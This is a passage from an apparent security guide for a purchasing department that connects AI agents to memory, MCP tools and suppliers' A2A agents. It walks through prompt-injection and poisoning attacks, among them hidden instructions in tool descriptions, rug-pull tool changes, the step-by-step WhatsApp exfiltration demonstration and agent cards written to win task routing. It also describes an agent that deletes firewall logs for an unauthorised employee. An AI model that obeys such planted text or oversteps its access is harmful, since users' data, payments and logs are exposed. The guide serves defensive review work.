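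The software can detect tampering by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and checking whether the text still produces the same code. A hash can reveal that an entry has changed but not that it is harmful, so an entry that was false from the start passes the check. Hashes are more useful for linked documents. If Ash, the agent that followed an editable set of rules, had saved a hash of the page along with the link, its software could have detected the later changes.

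Even an entry that passes all these checks should not authorise certain actions. In the department, no entry should be enough to release a payment, change bank details, add a recipient for confidential data or waive a check. The agent can use an entry to explain or suggest such an action, but permission must come from a person or the system that holds the official record.

### Why a warning isn't a barrier

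A developer can also warn the model about what it is reading. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Shub Argha of Arcade.dev describes a server that puts a notice before stored context, telling the agent that another agent wrote it and that it may be out of date. In Argha's controlled tests, the notices reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

Argha's summary of the test doesn't identify the models or tasks, give the number of trials or define contamination, so readers can't use the figures to predict how well a warning would work elsewhere. Argha also says some kinds of attack remain unsolved. The notice is one part of a larger design that rates the risk of each write, records who wrote what and when, and uses hashes to detect changed files.

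AAIF calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The warning is only more text in the context, and the model may follow the entry instead if the entry is more specific and persuasive. Attackers can also retry. If 33.3% were the chance of success for each independent attempt, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The department should use a warning because it is easy to add and helps with honest mistakes, but it can't replace a rule that prevents the invoice agent from paying.

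### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates them as the data moves, and checks them before an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which uses a label with two parts. One part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people on both lists may read it:

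readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if buyers and contract managers may read one note, and contract managers and accounts clerks may read another, only contract managers may read a summary of both.

Before the agent calls a tool, software that isn't a language model can enforce two rules:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take an action with consequences only if its decision rests entirely on trusted data.
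- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

These rules alone would soon stop most agents, because a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the context and gives the main model only a name for it, such as "schedule 1". The main model can use that name to pass the text to a tool without reading it. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns an answer, which the developer can restrict to yes or no.

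In the department, that separate model could read Halden's schedule and report whether the valves will arrive before 3 June. Hidden instructions could still make its answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to reveal prices.

If the labels and rules are correct, FIDES guarantees that forbidden data doesn't pass directly into a tool call. An outsider can still draw conclusions from what the agent does. If the purchasing agent asks about express delivery only when stock is low, Halden can work out that stock is low. The guarantee doesn't cover false content either, so a malicious email could still make the separate model produce an empty summary.

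Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 of the planted attacks, and FIDES with checks carried out none. AgentDojo's scoring had counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the team reclassified them after inspecting them. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
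|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

In the paper's headline comparison, FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent, with the checks switched on for both. A company switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES would see task completion fall by about 34 percentage points. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids. Better models reduce the rest of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

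CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design in which one model turns the user's request into a plan before any outside text can influence it, and a second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the rules before making it. If a planted instruction changes a recipient's address, the program can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

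The same paper reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance", which is less informative than a completion rate. A reviewer should ask for rates on the company's own tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in the program that runs the plans. The program uses a restricted form of Python, and features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

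Later work has reduced the loss in task completion for some kinds of task. Kim and colleagues, a team that includes several of the FIDES researchers, applied the method to agents that run commands on a computer. They compared their system, Flowsh, with a loosely restricted environment that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but the agent completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the requests fell by a factor of 22.5 and completion by 9.7 points. These losses are much smaller than those for FIDES, but the tasks differ and users could approve blocked actions.

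Flowsh also stores labels with files, so a later session that reads a file inherits its restrictions. Shared memory needs the same feature. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saves a financial forecast in one session and puts it into a report in another. FIDES can't trace where the forecast came from, because its labels disappear when the first session ends. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry and can run underneath FIDES. It also protects labels cryptographically, since anyone who can write directly to an unprotected store could change them.

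*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory defences on an email assistant. The attacks entered the assistant's memory through an email and stayed inactive until the user discussed a subject such as tax or health. In most set-ups, the defences cut the attacks' success rate from as much as 100% to between 0% and 5%. The strictest defence, which has a formal proof of security, stopped every attack. The researchers optimised the attacks against each defence, so this is stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks. However, the defences also made the assistant less useful. This loss varied widely and could make a defence impractical for some tasks.

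In systems with several agents, *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with messages and retrieved entries. A model's explanation can't remove a label. The system releases protected data only if a rule confirms that the task needs it and that the recipient has permission. The department's three agents could share such labels, but the company can't rely on Halden to apply them, so it has to treat everything Halden sends as untrusted at first.

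No one has found a precise way to track labels through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the safe approach is to give a model's output all the labels of its inputs, which accounts for much of the lost usefulness. A company can still benefit from adopting only part of such a system. Source labels on memories and a strict check before payments would protect the department's most dangerous action while leaving most of its work unchanged.

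### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 security specialists and organisations (OWASP, 2025). Many companies use the list for reviews. Its entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, this includes the poisoning of searchable document stores.

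Vectorize, which sells memory software, summarises three attack routes in *OWASP ASI06* (2026) and pairs each with a defence. The summary is in Vectorize's words, not OWASP's.

| Route | Defence | In the department |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted material enters the store through documents, chats or tools | Check every entry before saving it | Label Halden's statements and keep them out of payment rules |
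| Shared context carries an attack from one user to another | Separate users, agents, sessions and organisations | Give accounts and contracts their own stores |
| An agent summarises crafted text into memory | Detect injected instructions before saving, and resolve contradictions later | Keep the original source on every claim in a summary |

The security company PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* page also recommends provenance scores, gradual removal of unverified entries, and human review before an agent uses a high-risk memory. Of these controls, detecting injected instructions should get the least weight, because detectors have repeatedly missed false statements that looked like ordinary facts.

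A case from Cisco shows why a memory entry's authority matters. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of ASI06 describes how a routine software installation let malicious text into Claude Code's memory. Claude Code placed users' memories in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model trusts highly, so the text affected other projects and survived restarts. Anthropic closed that path by removing the memories from the system prompt, which works even if nobody recognises the text as malicious.

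### Rules for four kinds of entry

The department can put most of its rules into one table:

| Entry | Who may write it | Which agent may read it | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's note, such as the Halden discount | Purchasing agent, after a buyer confirms the wording | Purchasing | Draft orders, which a buyer must approve |
| Supplier's statement, such as a delivery date | The memory software, with the supplier's name attached | Purchasing | Answers that name the supplier as the source |
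| Contract term | Contracts agent, after a manager compares it with the signed contract | Contracts | Advice to contract managers |
| Payment rule | The head of accounts, on a settings page that no agent can change | Invoice | Whether a payment can go ahead |

When Halden's schedule includes a line claiming that its invoices don't need delivery records, the software stores the line as a supplier's statement. The claim keeps Halden's label even if a later summary rewords it as "usual practice". When the €1,800 invoice arrives, the invoice agent's login can't retrieve the line. Even if someone has set the permissions wrongly and the agent retrieves it, the payment system still requires a delivery record because only the head of accounts can change that rule, so the invoice waits for a clerk.

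The same rules can block a helpful entry. Suppose Halden's agent mentions that an invoice for €1,500 contains a pricing error and that a corrected one for €1,200 will follow. The statement is true, but the software stores it as a supplier's statement, so the invoice agent never sees it. The delivery record matches the invoice, the invoice agent pays €1,500, and the company has to recover €300.

The department could avoid this by letting suppliers' statements hold a payment for a clerk to check but never release one. Someone who got false text into Halden's replies could then delay payments, but a clerk can correct a delay more easily than a payment to the wrong person. The payment software could search the statements for the invoice number, so the supplier's text would not need to enter the invoice agent's context.

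## Reviewing a tool or data system before connecting it

Rules for memory control what an agent saves but don't limit what it can fetch or change through a tool. The department should set those limits before connecting a tool, because the tool's description can influence the model as soon as it enters the context.

### Six questions in order

The review starts with the tool's owner and purpose, because the purpose determines what access is excessive. If nobody can name an owner or a purpose, the review can end.

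1. **Who owns the tool, and what is it for?** The owner is whoever can change the program, which may not be the company whose data it provides. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. The purpose should be a specific task, such as looking up an order.
2. **What data can it read?** The answer depends on the permissions of the account behind the tool. A tool called "order status" may use an account that can read the whole database.
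3. **What can it change or send?** MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. An account without write permission is a much stronger safeguard.
4. **What text can it put into the agent's context?** This includes descriptions, results, error messages and requests for more input. The reviewer should list everyone who can write any of it, such as the suppliers who type delivery notes in the order database.
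5. **Where does its output go?** It may end up in memory, logs or a cache, which is a temporary copy kept to save time. Since July, MCP servers have had to mark some results, including documents, "public" or "private" to show whether shared systems may cache them. A wrong mark could expose one user's document to others.
6. **Who else uses the connection?** The reviewer should count people, agents and the other tools in the same session. The maintainers point out that a tool for searching email isn't safe or dangerous on its own, so adding one tool means reviewing the existing ones again.

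### Four ways a tool connection goes wrong

**A tool's description can contain hidden instructions.** The security company Invariant Labs gave the coding agent Cursor a tool for adding two numbers (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025). The tool's description also included instructions to read files containing login keys and put their contents in an extra text field. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the keys. A reviewer therefore needs to read the full description that the model receives, not the short version on the user's screen.

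**A tool's owner can change it after the company has approved it.** A server can offer a harmless description and later replace it with a harmful one, which security researchers call a rug pull. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the approved version and checking the tool's description against a hash. If the description changes, the company can block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. A hash of the description can't detect changes to the server's code, so a company that can run its own copy of the server should pin the code's version too.

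**A tool can imitate another.** An attacker can publish a tool with a name identical or similar to a trusted tool's. The NSA warns that MCP clients often can't specify exactly which tool to call, so a call may go to the wrong one. A company's list of approved tools should therefore identify each tool by server and version as well as name. A malicious tool can also interfere with a trusted one without copying its name. In another Invariant Labs test, the description of a fake calculator made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified a different recipient.

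**An attacker can use a tool parameter to collect the conversation history.** In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a tool's description contains an instruction for the model to send the whole conversation when a common phrase appears. The trigger could also be a pattern, such as the format of a bank account number. A short trial might not trigger the instruction, so the reviewer should examine every parameter and remove any that the task doesn't need. Software can limit the length and format of the values passed in the remaining parameters.

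Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, lists equivalents of all four attacks for A2A, where an attacker can use a false or altered agent card instead of a tool description.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025, researchers combined several of these failures in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled as the attacker. The attack worked as follows:

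1. The second server offered a tool that returned a random fact, and the user approved it.
2. The next time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions for using WhatsApp's message tool. Cursor didn't alert the user to the change.
3. When the user asked the agent to send a message, it replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and added the chat history already in its context.
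4. The trusted WhatsApp tool sent the message.

The attack worked without the agent calling the attacker's tool, because the agent only had to read the tool's description. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped. The user had to approve the WhatsApp message, but the approval window showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen history out of sight to the right.

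Two days later, the researchers added an experiment without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing hidden instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was harder to get working, and the researchers suggest that models may treat a tool's results as less authoritative than its description. The experiments show that both attacks are possible, but the researchers don't report a success rate for either.

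The protocol has changed since then, but the central weakness remains. In May 2026, the NSA still warned that a trusted server could often gain new capabilities or access without fresh approval. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), on the July release, says tool lists no longer vary between connections and should keep a consistent order. This makes changes easier to detect, but a malicious server can ignore both rules. None of the listed changes requires a client to ask for the user's approval again when a tool's description changes.

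WhatsApp connections have also had more ordinary security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a WhatsApp MCP server that didn't require a login for requests from other programs on the same computer, so those programs could use it to send messages and steal files. A review of tool descriptions wouldn't have found this flaw, which version 0.2.1 fixed.

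### Whose identity the agent uses

When an agent calls a tool, it can log in as itself or act under the user's identity.

| Identity | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | The log shows that the agent acted, and the company can switch off its access separately | Every user can benefit from all the agent's permissions |
| The user's | The agent can't do anything the user isn't allowed to do | A manipulated agent can do everything the user can |
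| Both | The system can check the agent's permissions and the user's | It takes more work to build, and the system has to support it |

The NSA uses the GitHub MCP server to illustrate the risk of letting tools act under a user's identity. Users gave the server's tools blanket permission to act for them, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy material from a private code repository to a public one, even though the user wanted help with only one project.

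As with memory, the login for the order database should identify both the agent and the user. The department should allow only what both have permission to do:

permitted actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

If a buyer may read and change valve orders but the agent may only read orders, then the agent, when acting for that buyer, can read valve orders but can't change them or read other orders. An agent that runs a job overnight without a user needs its own identity, with permissions for that job alone.

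A server can pass on the user's identity without passing on the user's token, the digital pass that proves a login. MCP forbids a server from forwarding a token it received from a client to another service, so the server has to obtain a separate token for that service. If the server forwarded the client's token, the other service might treat an unchecked token as if the server had checked it, and its logs might not show which program made the request.

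### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a person who isn't allowed to do it. Suppose each buyer may see only the orders in their own product group, and the order database enforces this when buyers log in directly. But the purchasing agent has its own login, which can read all 25,000 orders.

A packaging buyer asks the agent what the company pays Halden for valves. The agent calls the database, which accepts the agent's authorised account and returns the price. The buyer didn't steal a password or trick the model, and the database followed its rules. The mistake was to check only the agent's permission, not the buyer's.

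The same problem can arise when an agent takes actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own account has permission. The log system should either check whether the employee may delete logs or block the agent from deleting them for anyone.

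Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term for a narrower problem. An MCP server may connect many client programs to another company's service through one shared registration. After a user consents once, the service may skip its consent screen when an attacker's program makes a request through the same server, which can give the attacker access without the user's approval. To prevent this, the server has to ask for consent separately for each client program. This login problem needs a different fix from the packaging buyer seeing valve prices, which requires checking the buyer's permissions in the order database.

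### When every tool call is authorised

Shared memory can reveal data to the wrong person even if the database checks both identities:

1. A valve buyer asks for Halden's price. The database confirms that the buyer and the agent may see it, and returns €41 per valve.
2. The software saves "Halden charges €41 per valve" to the memory that all 40 buyers share.
3. A packaging buyer asks the agent about Halden.
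4. The software retrieves the sentence, and the agent gives the buyer the price.

The database never receives the packaging buyer's question, so its access controls can't block the question. Its log records one proper request from an authorised buyer. A reviewer who checks only tool calls would find nothing wrong.

A saved result needs the same reader restrictions as the original record, including any later changes to them. A buyer who moves to another product group may lose access to a valve order in the database but still see its price through an old memory. Looking up order data each time instead of saving it avoids this, because the database then checks the person's current permissions.

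### What MCP requires and leaves open

The latest MCP release, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The table combines the release's main rules with those in the security guidance. The required rules come mostly from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Required | Recommended | Left to the developer or company |
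|---|---|---|
| A server must reject tokens that a login service issued for another server | Login services should issue tokens that expire quickly | Whether the server requires a login at all |
| A server must not forward a client's token to another service | Clients should start with few permissions and request more when needed | Which employees may see which records |
| A server that shares one registration between clients must get consent for each client | Companies should restrict what a server running on a user's computer can access | What the model writes in a free-text parameter |
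| A server must not accept a state handle as proof of identity | Servers should tie each handle to a user | Whether a changed tool needs new approval |

A state handle is an identifier that lets a server continue earlier work, such as filling a shopping basket. The July release removed sessions from the protocol, so servers now pass these handles as ordinary tool parameters. If a server accepts a handle without checking who sent it, someone who guesses or copies the handle could open another user's basket. A reviewer can test for this by creating a handle as one user and trying to use it as another.

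The recommendation to begin with few permissions can fail when the server doesn't specify which permissions a client needs, because the client may then request every permission the server lists. A user who approves the request could give the agent far more access than the task needs. The reviewer should check both the server's list and the permissions in an actual token.

MCP can't enforce its own rules, and a server may still use an older release of the protocol, so the reviewer should ask which release it uses and test the most important requirements. For example, a server should reject a valid token issued for a different service. Passing that test doesn't show that the server's tool descriptions are honest or that its database account has only the permissions it needs.

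### What government agencies advise

The six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the invoice agent's automatic payments and the purchasing agent's access to confidential prices. If the department keeps either, it should record the reason and who accepted the risk.

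For agents that do go into use, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend these controls on identities and permissions:

- Give each agent its own identity and keys, and refuse access to agents that aren't on an approved list.
- Check permission for every request. If software checks only when the agent starts, the agent may keep access it should have lost.
- For powerful actions, issue credentials only when the agent needs them.
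- Let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.

For tools, they recommend an approved list of versions and plain descriptions without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

The NSA also recommends that a company allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses and run the server itself when it handles private data. The company should log the exact parameters of each call and scan its network for MCP servers that nobody approved. The log needs protection too, because the parameters can contain confidential information.

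The NSA wrote its guidance before the July release, so its comments on protocol sessions apply mainly to older servers. Its warnings about optional logins and changes without approval still matter.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft proposal for a project on agent identity. It is about how organisations should identify agents and control their access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

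NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still inviting feedback, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. A vendor therefore can't use this draft as proof that its product meets a finished NIST standard. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST also plans to adapt its general security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

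### Narrowing access to the order database

Suppose the order database's first connection gave the purchasing agent full read and write access through one login. The department later made it read-only, but any buyer could still use the agent to see any order. The six questions lead to a narrower connection:

| Question | Full access | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | IT department; "help with orders" | IT department; look up specific orders |
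| Data it can read | All 25,000 orders | Orders in the buyer's product group, up to 50 at a time |
| Actions it can take | Add, change or delete any order | None |
| Text it puts into the context | The whole record, including suppliers' notes | Fixed fields; notes only when needed, labelled with the supplier's name |
| Where its output goes | Shared memory and logs | Protected logs, but not shared memory |
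| Who uses it | All 40 buyers through one login | The same buyers, but the database checks each buyer and the agent |

The agent still prepares draft orders through a separate tool. The table below compares the original connection, the read-only version and the result of the review.

| Request | Full access | Read-only | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve buyer asks what order 4471 contains | Works | Works | Works |
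| A packaging buyer asks for the price on order 4471 | Works | Works | Fails because the order is in another product group |
| A supplier's note tells the agent to change the delivery address | Could work | Fails | Fails |
| A valve buyer asks the agent to correct a quantity directly | Works | Fails | Fails; the agent can prepare a draft |
| A buyer asks which of the 300 suppliers is late most often | Works | Works | Fails because the agent can't read enough orders |

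Read-only access stops the supplier's instruction from changing the order, but the packaging buyer can still see the price unless both identities are checked. The review also blocks the useful question about late deliveries. The department can still answer that question with a separate report that gives each supplier's number of late deliveries but no prices or individual orders.

Before connecting the tool, the reviewer should try all five requests with test accounts and harmless test records. When the packaging buyer asks for the price, the database itself has to deny the request, even if the model also refuses it.

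## Reviewing an outside agent before connecting to it

The company owns the order database, so the department could restrict what the purchasing agent reads there. Halden's agent runs on Halden's servers, where the department can't inspect or change anything. A reviewer can test that agent from outside but has to ask Halden about the rest.

### What the reviewer can't see

| Hidden part | What could go wrong | What the department can do |
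|---|---|---|
| Model | Halden switches to a cheaper model that follows planted instructions more readily | Treat every reply as untrusted, whatever the model |
| Memory | The agent saves the department's questions and draws on them when it answers other customers | Send only the three agreed fields, and agree on a deletion date |
| Tools | The agent can write to Halden's sales system, so a question about delivery reaches the people who set prices | Assume that Halden's sales staff can read every question |
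| Subcontractors | The agent passes the order number to a haulage firm's agent | Ask for a list of recipients and notice of new ones |
| Later changes | Halden changes any of these after the review | Give the approval an end date |

Because A2A lets agents keep these details private, a client can't verify what a remote agent does with a task or with the credentials it collects, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak*. Halden's written answers are unverified promises, but they still have some value because the department can hold a long-standing supplier to a contract. That would be much harder with an unknown developer.

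The reviewer should check the operator and address first, because the agent card is of no use if nobody can establish who published it. The reviewer should then check the card, the login, the authorisation and the data terms, in that order.

### The operator and the address

Halden should name an employee who is responsible for the agent. If a software firm runs the agent for Halden, that firm can read every message, so the review has to cover the firm as well.

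The department also needs the agent's genuine address. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry for looking it up. Software can fetch a card from a fixed location on a company's web domain, search a private catalogue, or use an address entered by hand. For a known supplier, entering the address by hand is safest, provided it comes from the buyer's usual contact and not from an unexpected email.

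An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where clients send tasks. Ghumare calls this shadowing. Everything a reviewer would normally read on the copied card is correct, so the reviewer has to compare the address with the one from Halden.

A card can list several addresses in order of preference. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client connects only to the first one it can use. The reviewer's test program and the purchasing agent may support different formats and therefore connect to different addresses, so the reviewer has to check every address on the card.

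Microsoft advises its customers to review and track the A2A endpoints they add, and to use endpoints that trusted providers host themselves rather than proxies. A proxy relays messages between the two sides, and its operator can read or alter them. The advice against proxies makes most sense when a stranger runs the proxy. Microsoft's own Foundry platform puts some registered agents behind a proxy to control and monitor access, and a company might reasonably do the same.

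A valid security certificate shows that the software has reached a particular web domain, but not that the domain belongs to Halden. Even the right domain can be dangerous if an attacker has taken it over and replaced the card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, consider this worse than a fake domain because the attacker inherits any approval the real company had earned.

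### How a false card attracts tasks

In some systems, a model reads the agents' cards to choose which agent gets each task. *Agent In the Middle*, from the SpiderLabs research team at the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates how an attacker can exploit this. A security tester built a host agent and four dummy agents on one computer. Three of the dummies had accurate cards, for repeating text, reporting the weather and converting currencies. The fourth card described its agent as good at everything and included an instruction for the host to prefer it.

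The tester asked what one British pound was worth in US dollars. In its reasoning, the host's model identified the currency agent as the most suitable, but it selected the rogue agent.

The rogue agent then receives whatever the user sent, and it can return a slightly wrong exchange rate that nobody notices. The tester imagined an attacker who has broken into one minor agent and would normally see only that agent's tasks. The attacker can rewrite that agent's card to attract tasks meant for the other agents.

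The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it doesn't measure how often. The tester reported asking one unnamed model one question, and the dummy agents returned fixed answers. An attacker would also need to control an agent on the host's list or get a new one added. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a host model treats text in a card as an instruction.

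Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for public cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310. They also defined ten ways to manipulate a card. Some are subtler than the SpiderLabs card:

- The card quotes an accuracy figure with nothing to support it, so that the agent ranks higher.
- Each skill on the card looks harmless, but together they allow something the user never intended.
- A skill doesn't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions from a weather agent.
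- Part of the text addresses the automated checker and asks it to approve the card.

The same team built a checker that combines fixed rules with a language model. With the best model, it detected 97.0% of the attacks the team added to real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On 260 invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. A vendor that says it "scans agent cards with AI" should therefore name the model and give its results.

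Even with the best result, the checker would raise many false alarms if malicious cards are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cards were malicious, it would flag 97 of those and about 168 of the 9,900 harmless cards, so almost two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. That may be acceptable if people review the flagged cards, but a company shouldn't rely on the checker to decide by itself which agents to admit.

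The purchasing department can avoid the problem because it already knows which agent it needs. Its software can send every delivery query about a Halden order to Halden's approved address, rather than letting a model choose. It can also give the purchasing agent a description that the department wrote, so the card's text never enters the context. But buyers can't use a new Halden skill until someone adds it.

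### What a signature on the card proves

An operator can sign its agent card, and a client can check the signature. The process has four steps:

1. Halden's software puts the card into a standard format, leaving out the signature field.
2. It calculates a signature from the result with a private key that only Halden should have.
3. The department's software fetches the card and puts it into the same format.
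4. It checks the signature with Halden's public key. If anyone has changed the signed content, the check fails.

AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide from a framework for building agents, describes the tampering that signing an agent's card prevents. Someone who could alter the card might redirect calls to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent doesn't have.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this exact card, but not that the key belongs to Halden or that the card is truthful. The signature covers only the card, so Halden could replace the agent's model without invalidating the signature.

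The department also needs to check the public key. A2A allows a signature to include a web address where the client can download this key. If the client trusts any such address, an attacker can replace the card, sign the new one with their own key and include that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The department should confirm Halden's public key with its contact and store a copy, which A2A also allows.

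Signing a card is optional. The specification recommends in one passage that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, and in another that they verify signatures when present. A client that follows only the second recommendation would accept a card whose signature an attacker had removed. The department knows that Halden signs its card, so the department's software should reject an unsigned one.

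Some agents also provide an extended card after login, which can list more skills and differ between customers. A2A recommends that clients use it instead of the public card for the rest of the session. A reviewer who reads only the public card may approve a different card from the one the software later uses. The reviewer should log in with the department's account and save a hash of the extended card, so that the software can block the connection if the card changes. Even a typing correction by Halden would then interrupt the service, which is tolerable with one supplier but might not be with hundreds.

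### Login and the buyer's identity

A2A requires a server to check credentials on every request, according to the login rules on its card. But an operator doesn't have to declare any, and Microsoft offers unauthenticated access as an option for its A2A connections. An agent that gives out customers' delivery dates without requiring a login should fail the review.

As with a tool, the department then has to choose whose identity to send. According to Microsoft's *Enable incoming A2A on a Foundry agent (preview)*, a calling agent can either pass on the end user's identity or log in as a service, which hides the individual user from the remote agent.

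A service login is better for Halden, because a delivery date doesn't depend on which buyer asks and Halden doesn't need employees' names. But Halden then can't tell a valve buyer from a packaging buyer, so a packaging buyer who isn't allowed to see order 4471 in the company's database could still get its delivery date through Halden. The department's software has to check the buyer's permission before it sends the question.

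The original customer's identity can also be lost when Halden's agent calls a haulage firm's agent, because A2A doesn't pass it on. Lotfi and colleagues found that a malicious agent in the middle of such a chain could collect credentials that others had forwarded, because agents further along can't verify who made the original request. The department's login should therefore work only at Halden.

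A remote agent can also pause a task to ask for another credential, for example to use a different service. A2A recommends supplying it directly to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure channel. If the credential is sent in the messages, every agent in the chain may be able to read it. Ghumare adds that a pause doesn't authorise anything, and that a credential supplied for one pause doesn't cover later messages in the task. The purchasing agent shouldn't have any credentials to hand over, so its software should refer these requests to a person.

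### Authorisation on Halden's side

Authorisation determines what a caller may see and do once a login has established who it is. A2A requires a server to check authorisation on every operation and to return only what the caller may see. But each agent defines its own authorisation model, which it can base on users, roles, projects or whole organisations.

Two agents can therefore both comply with A2A even if one shows each buyer only their own tasks and the other shows each buyer everything anyone at their company has asked. With Halden, the essential boundary is between customers.

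| Subject | Required by A2A 1.0 | Recommended | Up to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encryption in production | Clients check the server's certificate | Where to host the agent |
| Login | Servers check credentials under the rules on the card | Operators replace credentials regularly | Which login method to use, if any |
| Authorisation | Servers check every operation and limit the results | Operators document their model | Who may see which tasks |
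| Agent card | Operators make a card available | Clients verify signatures | Whether to sign the card |
| Callbacks | Servers include the agreed credentials | Servers reject internal addresses | Whether to offer callbacks |
| Stored data | Operators comply with data protection law | Operators set retention periods and offer deletion | What to keep, and for how long |

Operators can't rely on the A2A .NET toolkit, a set of components for building agents on Microsoft's .NET platform, to take care of the required items. According to the A2A Project's *Security Guide* for the toolkit, it applies no login or authorisation checks and enforces no tenant boundaries. It also doesn't tie tasks, callback settings or finished output to the customer who created them, so the developer has to add that link.

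The guide also lists prompt injection between agents among the problems the toolkit can't prevent, and tells developers to treat all output from remote agents as untrusted. These limits aren't defects, since a toolkit has no way to identify Halden's customers. But Halden can't answer a question about customer separation just by saying that it uses the official toolkit.

The guide suggests better questions:

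- **How does the agent identify the customer?** It should use the login. If it relies on a customer number in the message, one customer could enter another's.
- **Where does it store tasks?** The toolkit's built-in memory store is only for development and testing, and has no access controls, encryption or retention policy.
- **What do its error messages contain?** Unless the developer changes the default, an unexpected error can reveal internal details to the caller.

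The reviewer should also ask Halden for two test accounts that represent different customers. The reviewer creates a task with one account, then tries to open, list and cancel it with the other. Every attempt should fail, even with the correct task number. A2A recommends returning the same "not found" error whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it, so that nobody can use the errors to find out which tasks exist.

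### Histories shared under a contextId

The test should also cover the contextId, which links tasks in one conversation, because A2A recommends that agents use the shared context to make their answers more relevant.

Lotfi and colleagues converted the A2A 1.0 specification into a formal model and looked for attacks that would work even if everyone followed every rule and used every optional protection. They found 11 weaknesses. One of the most severe is that A2A doesn't tie a contextId to its owner. If another customer with a valid login obtained the department's contextId, they could start a task in the same conversation. The answer might draw on the department's earlier questions, and the intruder's message could influence what Halden's agent later tells the department.

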